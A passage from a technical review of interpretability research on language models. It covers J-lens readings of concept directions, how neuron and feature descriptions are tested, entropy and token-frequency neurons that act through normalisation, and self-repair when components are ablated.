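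The best evidence that J-lens directions affect a model's output comes from changing them. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the soccer component with an equally large rugby component made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as animals and countries, similar swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

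The J-lens does not work everywhere. *J-Lens, a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The replication averaged over 30 sequences, and later 150, while the original used a thousand. Increasing the sample to 150 barely changed the results, so too little data may not fully explain the failure. But the J-lens isn't quite meant to rank the next token correctly, and GPT-2 is much older and weaker than Claude.

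### What the average leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses that concept in that prompt. The average keeps the general tendency, but predicting a particular output also requires knowing how the model uses the concept in that prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They use a quantity called context coherence to measure how far the contexts agree. For a given direction, context coherence is the length of the average response to a small push along that direction, divided by the average length of the separate responses. It is 1 if the responses all point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.

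The table below shows four imaginary directions, each tested in four contexts. For simplicity, it gives only the logit of "John" instead of the whole final vector.

| Direction | Change in the logit of "John" in each context | Average | Context coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | +2, +2, +2, −2 | +1 | 0.5 |
| C | +4, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | 1 |
| D | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 0 |

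Directions A, B and C have the same average. A forecast of +1 is right in every context for A, has the wrong sign in one context in four for B, and is wrong in every context for C, even though C's coherence is a perfect 1. Direction D would look irrelevant, but it has a sizeable effect in every context.

Ostrow and colleagues give a simple reason why a direction's effect might change. If a prompt includes the rule "today is opposite day", the model has to process everything else in light of that rule. They also show that the J-lens favours directions with large effects that stay consistent across tokens and contexts. In four open models, the directions it picked out were more coherent than random ones. This is reassuring about directions the lens picks out, but less so about an arbitrary neuron's output vector, which may combine several directions, some of them incoherent.

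In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, injecting the direction for a concept strongly affected the output only when the context called for a report, even though the lens reads that concept well. They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and injected the direction for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" where its reply had to name the thought, but not earlier.

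A revised version, the J++ lens, addresses a different problem. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. It uses eight clusters, and the weights can be negative (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

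Ayonrinde and Lindsey say that, in practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The revised lens shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still uses a single table per layer, applying the same one to a sentence about passwords and a sentence about the Gospels. It therefore gives a cleaner average but no more information about the particular context.

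### Three objections to studying neurons

Shone and Dunlap use J-lens readings of output vectors to revisit three reasons researchers have given for abandoning single neurons. They check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

The first objection is that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that when a neuron fired, it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron would count as having unrelated triggers but not as adding unrelated concepts. Their finding covers only concepts added at the same time, and a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative may add one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

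The largest Gemma 3 model in the tests by inneratom-ai needs about 286,000 neurons per token. If even 1% of those added two unrelated concepts, there would be nearly 3,000 mixed additions for each token. The J-lens also has directions only for single-token concepts, so it could miss a second concept that takes several words to express.

The second objection is that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer, so the outputs of neurons in different layers can't be interpreted in the same way. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The J-lens exists because representations change with depth, but Gurnee and colleagues say that the plain logit lens captures much of the same structure, with the largest differences in early layers. Both findings fit a model whose representations change early and then stay fairly stable.

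A stable vocabulary solves only part of the forecasting problem. If "John" means roughly the same thing in layers 15 and 28, the same method can label both neurons. But many more layers follow the neuron in layer 15, so its contribution may have quite different effects.

The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They add that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. That helps someone explain an answer after the model has given it, but forecasting the answer from one neuron remains hard because the other neurons may produce "John" without it.

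*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines whether and how strongly the neuron adds its fixed vector. The context also determines what the later layers do with the added vector, but the phrase doesn't cover this.

### Early tests of neuron descriptions

Researchers had doubts about input-based descriptions well before the John neuron. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations, and a program scored the description by comparing these predictions with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the best-scoring descriptions.

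The first test was whether the descriptions matched the inputs that made the neurons fire. When a test sentence contained something that fitted a neuron's description, the neuron fired 64% of the time. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. When a neuron fired, the text fitted its description only 50% of the time. Descriptions with higher official scores did no better (the correlation was −0.1).

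Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. The OpenAI project scored each description on ten examples, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers. But few random passages mention 2001, so the mistake will almost never appear among the ten examples.

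Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons influence the output as their descriptions suggest. To test a neuron labelled "years", for example, an experimenter gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which it completes correctly, and replaces the neuron's value with its value from a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the second prompt. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

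The test is strict because, if many neurons represent the year together, as Shone and Dunlap's third finding would suggest, changing one of them may have no visible effect even if its label is correct. Still, anyone who had used these labels to predict the effect of changing a neuron would have done badly.

### Describing a feature by its effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al.) compares input-based and output-based descriptions of features. One of its examples resembles the John neuron: a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", where "war" is the right word in a commercial setting.

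In their input-based method, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask it for a description. In one output-based method, they use the feature's vocabulary projection instead. In another, they amplify the feature on 32 random prompts and record which tokens' logits change most. They applied all three methods to SAE features and to 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that contains the John neuron.

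They then gave each description two tests:

- For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation.
- For the output test, the experimenters amplified the feature and collected the text that the model generated. A judge model had to pick this text out from two other sets, which came from amplifying random features. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

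Descriptions of Llama neurons based on activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for descriptions based on vocabulary projections. A more elaborate input-based method from the research lab Transluce reached 90%, but it also produced the description of the John neuron that leaves out "John". Even the best available method for predicting when neurons fire can therefore produce a description that omits what a neuron adds.

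The order was reversed on the output test. For SAE features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with input-based descriptions and about 57% with vocabulary projections. Across all the models and feature types, the two kinds of description differed by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points on one test or the other.

The output-based descriptions are better, but not good enough for confident forecasts. For features in MLP layers, even the higher scores were only 45 to 50%, when guessing would give 33%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes its features harder to steer with. They also call the test fairly noisy. The test is also easier than forecasting in one respect, because the judge only has to match a description to text that has already been generated.

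A feature's input and output descriptions often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and covered different but compatible aspects in 23%, as with the war feature. In another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Someone who knew only what activates a feature would often guess its effect correctly, but could not tell the similar cases from the others.

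### Features that detect and features that steer

A feature's position in the model gives some warning that its activation may not predict the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each of several thousand Gemma 2 features two scores. Both use the 20 top-ranked tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much the model's probability for one of the 20 tokens rises when the researchers strongly amplify the feature.

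Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was the opposite. Features in between tended to score low on both, which suggests they serve an intermediate purpose that neither score captures. The John neuron fits the late-layer pattern, although it is in a different model and is a neuron rather than an SAE feature.

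For example, a feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its projection, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, by contrast, has "hair" at the top of its projection and an output score of 0.81, but an input score of zero. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

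The "primary" feature affected the output, but it didn't promote the word on its label. It records that the current word is "primary", and later layers use this to predict what usually follows. A vocabulary projection can't show this step because it skips those layers. The J-lens should do better, at least if "school" follows "primary" in enough of the texts it averages over.

Selecting features by output score made steering more successful. The paper introducing AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, had reported scores of 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE features at two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Using only features with high output scores, Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47, which they describe as a two- to threefold gain. But they reached 0.29 and 0.39 without any selection, so selection itself raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The rest of the gain must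 have come from other differences in how they ran the test. Asking the model in the prompt, instead of steering it, scored about 1.07 at both layers.

The output score is also limited because Arad and colleagues compute it from a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They increase the feature's activation by ten times the value of the most active feature on that prompt, then calculate the score. A feature that matters only in discussions of passwords could score zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that a different measure, based on how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token, selected better features for steering in all three models it tested.

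### Features of the activations or features of the model

Some researchers argue more generally against looking for a model's concepts in its activations alone. Activations depend on the texts someone chose to run through the model as well as on the model itself, so a method that looks only for patterns in activations may find some that the model never uses.

Suppose two models are identical up to layer 15 and different afterwards. Their activations at layer 15 are the same on any text, so an SAE trained on those activations would find the same features in both. But one model's later layers might use a certain direction to recall names while the other's do not, and you could not detect this difference from the layer 15 activations.

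A second version of the argument is based on the fact that SAEs describe an activation as a sum of separate features. Suppose a model represents an elephant as a combination of attributes such as size and colour. Some later circuits use only the size, while others respond to the exact combination and recall facts about elephants. The SAE can describe the activation as "elephant" or as a list of attributes. The model uses both, but the SAE can't include both in full because the sum would count the same vector twice.

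One reply is that the attributes are the basic units and the elephant is a combination of them. The critics answer that the model has dedicated circuits for some combinations but not for many others, and that a list of attributes doesn't show which. Another reply is that researchers can use information about the later layers to decide which directions matter. The critics agree, but they think this concedes their point, because the main task is then to work out the features from the later computation.

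A third suggestion is to train a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. This takes some of the model's computation into account, but a transcoder may need many features to imitate something as simple as squaring a number.

Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues support the critics' main point. They split each of Claude's vectors for various concepts into two parts. The part built from a few J-lens directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size and used them in the swap experiment, the J-lens part brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. A method that ranked directions by their share of the variance would have put the more influential part last. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the J-lens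 can account for any share of the variance.

Studying neurons avoids part of the problem because the John neuron and its output vector belong to the model itself, so researchers don't have to infer them from a sample of activations. Tigges and colleagues also treat how similar a neuron's triggers are as secondary to the computation it takes part in. The choice of texts still affects what researchers call the neuron. Its input-based description depends on which texts they collected, and its J-lens reading depends on how the later layers behaved on average across a thousand prompts.

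## Neurons that change a model's confidence without favouring any word

Some neurons in a model's last MLP layer have unusually long output vectors that don't point towards any particular word. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they mainly change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Someone who sees one fire strongly learns almost nothing about which word comes next.

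Katz and Belinkov noticed these neurons in GPT-2 in 2023 and speculated that they added a constant bias. Wes Gurnee and others later found them independently and named them. Their long output vectors were puzzling, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any vector that did nothing. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons act through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the model scores each token.

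### Shrinking all the logits together

Let x be the final residual vector without the neuron, u a token's stored vector, a the neuron's activation and w its output vector. When the neuron fires, the token's logit becomes

logit = (x · u + a(w · u)) / σ(x + aw),

where σ measures the size of the whole vector. For an entropy neuron, w · u is close to zero for every token, so the top of the fraction hardly changes. But w is long, so adding it usually makes the vector longer and σ larger. Every logit then shrinks by the same factor.

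Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the neuron doubles σ, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token is still the most probable, so software that always takes the most probable token would produce the same text. Software that samples could produce different text. In ten draws with these probabilities, it would pick the first token every time in 24% of runs before the change and in less than 2% after it. Users can get the same effect by raising the "temperature", a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number.

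This neuron works mostly by changing σ, which the logit lens treats as fixed. The logit lens compares w with the vocabulary and gives every token a score near zero, so the neuron would look inert to anyone relying on those scores.

The change in σ also depends on what is already in the stream. In the table below, a neuron adds a vector of length 5 along a direction that affects no token. In every row, the logits without the neuron are 4, 2 and 0, which give the most likely token a probability of 86.7%.

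| Length of the part that affects tokens | Amount already along the neuron's direction | Logits multiplied by | Probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 | 83.7% |
| 40 | 0 | 0.99 | 86.5% |
| 10 | +10 | 0.78 | 79.9% |
| 10 | −10 | 1.26 | 92.1% |

In the last row, the neuron cancels half of what was there, which shortens the vector and makes the model more confident. So you can't tell from the activation and output vector alone whether confidence will rise or fall. The first two rows also suggest why entropy neurons need long output vectors. To double σ in the first row, the neuron would have to add a vector of length about 17, which is longer than the original vector.

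### Holding the normalisation still

Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer because their outputs don't pass through any later neurons or attention heads. These neurons can affect the model's output only by adding to the logits directly or by changing the scale of the normalisation. To separate the two effects, they set a neuron to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test with the scale frozen at its original value, which left only the direct effect.

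Freezing the scale removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The measurements covered 25,600 tokens of web text.

A long vector can have almost no direct effect on any of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to sort the directions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the stored token vectors amplify them. Amplification drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. The six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the remaining dozen or so directions, which the paper calls an effective null space.

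Similar neurons appear in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Differences in training may partly explain the gap. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout, which randomly switches off values during training, had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise identical version trained without it.

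### A hedge against confident mistakes

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to work as a hedge. It slightly worsens the model's score when the model is right and prevents a large penalty when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron fired and reduced the penalty.

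The effect is clearest in repeated text. Attention heads known as induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they capped neuron 2378 during the copy at its average activation in the original passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, it fell by up to 20%. Capping two of the other entropy neurons during the copy slightly raised the entropy, so these two had apparently been making the model more confident. The cancellation in the table's last row is one way a neuron could do this.

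They also traced what activates the neuron. Forcing the main induction head to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the activation stayed at about 8. This replacement kept the general signal but removed anything specific to the current token. A high activation therefore suggests that the model is repeating something, but doesn't indicate what it is repeating.

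In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing its changing scale with a fixed number, one block at a time, while continuing to train the models. The models predicted text almost as well as before. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three main entropy neurons no longer changed the loss, which is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. The average entropy of the model's predictions also fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and it became overconfident. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains all of this change, since other components also received less regular inputs.

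The same study measured how far a frozen scale misleads more generally. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of the direct effect with σ frozen were off by about 49% of the true effect on average. Without the normalisation the error was zero. (Removing any component changes σ for the rest, which is also one source of the compensation that complicates ablation.)

### When the favourite does change

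Ablating entropy neurons sometimes changes a model's answer, which multiplying all the logits by a positive number cannot do, because it keeps them in the same order. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what they learned in training. In one example, they told Phi-1.5 that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asked for the language. The model normally answered "English", but it copied "Japanese" from the prompt when 12 entropy neurons were held at their average values.

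Such switches were rare. Some 99.5% of the answers that Phi-1.5 had taken from its own knowledge stayed in that category. The clearest shift was among answers that had matched neither source, where 2.5% became copies of the prompt, compared with 0.3% when Tighidet and colleagues ablated random neurons instead. They report shifts towards copying of 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B.

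All these answers came from taking the most probable token, so sampling cannot explain the changes. In models with the older LayerNorm, a fixed bias added after the rescaling could reorder two close candidates. Llama's normalisation has no such bias, so the changes in its answers must come from the small direct effect these neurons still have on some tokens. Unusually, Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons have shorter output vectors than its other neurons, so a search for long vectors would miss them.

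Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, shows why a small change to a token's logit can matter. The usual test for an entropy neuron measures how much its effect varies across the vocabulary, counting every token equally. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "glass" by 0.2 and leaves 50,000 other tokens alone. The average squared change is less than a millionth, so the neuron appears to have almost no effect. But if "cup" led "glass" by only 0.1, the neuron has made "glass" the top prediction.

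Xu replaced the part of the final vector that lies along the 5% of directions the stored token vectors amplify least with its average. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length along random directions. Across ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, replacing the least-amplified part usually moved the logits less overall than the random changes did, but altered the prediction several times as much on average. It changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of texts, while random changes did so in 10 to 29%. The most probable tokens differ from each other along the least-amplified directions far more than tokens in general do.

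Xu froze the normalisation scale throughout, so none of this came through the normalisation. "Null space" is therefore a misleading name, at least for a band as wide as Xu's. The result is weaker evidence against the account of entropy neurons than it may seem, because Xu replaced everything that all the layers had written to the band, not just the output of a few neurons. The effect was also uneven, since the typical text showed almost no extra loss and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the total.

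Entropy neurons also do not explain every difference in confidence. Models often become more confident after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Mistral models before and after that stage. They found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. However, they compared weights, and post-training could still change how strongly earlier layers activate the neurons. A flatter set of token probabilities also does not explain how a model arrives at a statement such as "I'm 90% sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats that as a separate question, which the work on entropy neurons does not address.

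### Pushing towards or away from common words

A model that had no information about the preceding text could still assign each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, so "the" would get a much higher probability than "walrus". Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia 410M's predictions are, the closer they come to these frequencies. They also found neurons that move predictions toward or away from these frequencies, and called them token-frequency neurons.

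Such a neuron changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. If it subtracts 0.1 times the log frequency, the logit of a token falls by about 0.46 nats more than that of a token one hundredth as common. Unlike a pure entropy neuron, it can change which token has the highest logit, but it favours rare or common words as a class, regardless of their meaning.

Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by ablating each one and then restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction. If most of the neuron's effect disappeared, it had been working through word frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, changes along the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of some neurons. For others, the effect grew when those changes were removed, which means that they had been offsetting the neuron's other effects.

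Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions closer to general word frequencies. Its weights could easily suggest the opposite, because its output vector suppresses common words and promotes rare ones. But the model on average predicts common words more often than they occur, so suppressing them reduces the excess. If the model had underrated common words on some input, the same change would have moved its predictions further from the general frequencies.

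Other researchers have since found several more parts of language models that are tied to word frequency:

- *Emergent Specialization* (2025) followed Pythia models through training and found that a small group of neurons gradually acquires a large influence on rare words.
- In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) found that rare tokens depend on specialist neurons scattered through the network, while common tokens do not.
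- *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied a few coordinates of the last layer with extreme values. Removing them made models predict common tokens less often and rare ones more often.

### Through attention in CLIP

A neuron's output vector can also look unimportant because its effect passes through later attention heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by picking the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. The image half of the version they tested is a transformer that cuts the image into patches. Its neurons directly contribute almost nothing to the final image vector, and that contribution is nearly the same for every image.

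What a neuron writes at a patch can still reach the output if a later head copies it into the class token, the extra token whose final vector represents the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the second-order effect. For each later head and each patch, the contribution is

activation at the patch × attention paid to the patch × a fixed vector for that neuron and head,

and the second-order effect is the sum of these. An activation of 2 on a patch that gets half of a head's attention multiplies the fixed vector by 1. If the head gives the patch only 1% of its attention, the same activation multiplies it by 0.02.

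When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced these contributions with their averages for every neuron in layer 9, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Averaging the activations themselves left accuracy at 52.3%, because other parts of the model partly compensated. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space captured most of that effect. That direction often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, and the researchers used these combinations to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified.

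*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025), a follow-up on a different design of CLIP, found that one direction per neuron was not enough. It split each neuron's contribution by the attention head that carried it. Accuracy stayed at 70.7% with one direction for each combination of neuron and head, but dropped to 66.9% with one direction for each neuron, and even four directions per neuron did not fully restore it. One neuron, for instance, contributed most on pictures of butterflies, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Such a neuron's effect on the output therefore depends on which heads attend to the patches where it fires.

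## Removing a component and finding that later layers compensate

When researchers remove a component of a language model that was raising the right answer's logit, the logit often falls by less than the component had been adding. The later layers now receive a different residual stream, so their outputs change too, which makes up some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, how much a component contributes to an answer can differ widely from how much the answer depends on it.

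Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head changes this direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

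A positive result means compensation only if the head had been raising the correct logit, because compensation for a head that had been lowering it comes out negative. A negative result for a head that had been raising the logit means the logit fell by more than the head added directly. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Self-repair can also exceed the direct effect. In the earlier example with two neurons, the first neuron added 0.5 to Y directly, but switching it off raised Y from 0.3 to 0.8. Self-repair is therefore 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, twice the neuron's direct effect.

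### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt and layer, they compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with outputs recorded on 15 other prompts.

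McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer might also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

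They also found a second kind of compensation. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the favourite token, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that had been promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance, so the compensation there would have been fairly easy to predict. The relation was weak in early and late layers.

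Dropout, one earlier explanation for why models learn to compensate, can't be the whole explanation because this model was trained without it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed one attention head at a time on ordinary text, replacing its output with the head's output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens for several Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for others, including Llama-7B. Since most heads matter for only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

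Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing the same head might lead to almost no compensation on one token and more than full compensation on another. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects on the right answer's logit, but these showed no clear correlation with how that logit changed when the head was removed.

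Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, the same step through which entropy neurons act. For a head with no later components to respond to it,

change in the logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect,

where σ and σ′ are the scale before and after the removal. The outputs of different components often point in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the final vector and enlarge every logit. If the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and σ/σ′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Rescaling also can't restore an answer that has lost first place.

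Another part of the compensation comes from neurons in later MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from firing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they found that a few neurons often accounted for much of it. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined for one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

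The neurons that compensate most vary by prompt, however. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

### A small effect does not mean an idle component

Removing components that contribute heavily to a model's output can have little effect, as an example from GPT-2 Small shows. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary", and three attention heads, known as name movers, help to produce that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads had compensated, with their joint contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those eight at their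 original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

The fall of 0.28 was much smaller than one would have forecast from the direct effects of the three name mover heads, but this does not mean that those heads had been doing very little.

The eight backup heads are also easy to underrate, because removing one from the intact model changes little. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measure taken from it in the intact model, including its activation and the effect of removing it alone. To find the backups, they measured the effect of removing each head with the name movers present and again without them, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. With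 the normalisation frozen, the effect of removing the backups still grew by about 80% as much, so rescaling explains little of the growth.

Redundancy can also occur within a single attention head. The head's attention weights must add up to 1, so suppressing one position shifts weight to the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a case where two positions hold the same information. Suppressing either one alone leaves the head's output unchanged, and only suppressing both reveals that the head was using them.

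### Is the repair an artefact of ablation?

Rushing and Nanda point out a serious problem with ablation, the method they use. It can put a model in an internal state that no input would produce, and training never taught the model to respond sensibly to such states. They had first assumed that the repair was purposeful, but the part due to normalisation turned out to be a side effect of the arithmetic. More of the apparent repair might be a side effect too.

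Setting a component's output to zero is the most drastic way to remove it. For one head in Pythia-160M, doing this reduced the normalisation scale on every token examined, compared with 99% of tokens when the output was replaced with an average and 91% when it was replaced with values from other text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) nevertheless uses zeros for its main experiments and repeats the experiments with averages as a check.

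Resampling replaces a component's value with its value from another input, so the replacement is one the model really produces. Like patching, it keeps whatever the inputs share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. But a value that is normal in one sentence may conflict with the rest of another. For example, replacing a head's output on a sentence about Rome with its output on a sentence about Paris removes information and may also add the wrong city.

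Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 Small, this value did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as averages. None of these replacements carries information about the current prompt, so they all delete the same amount, and the extra damage must come from spoofing. Resampling is therefore only a partial answer to the objection. Because spoofing makes a component look more important than it is and self-repair makes it look less important, a moderate ablation effect may result from two large errors that partly cancel.

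Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that researchers have been giving each prompt a different amount of ablation without knowing it. They studied pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the average of the two, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

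λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero doesn't remove the difference in either case. It gives the true statement a dose of −2, which more than reverses the signal, and the false statement a dose of +2, which exaggerates it. Uneven doses like these could account for some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

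### Measurements in newer models

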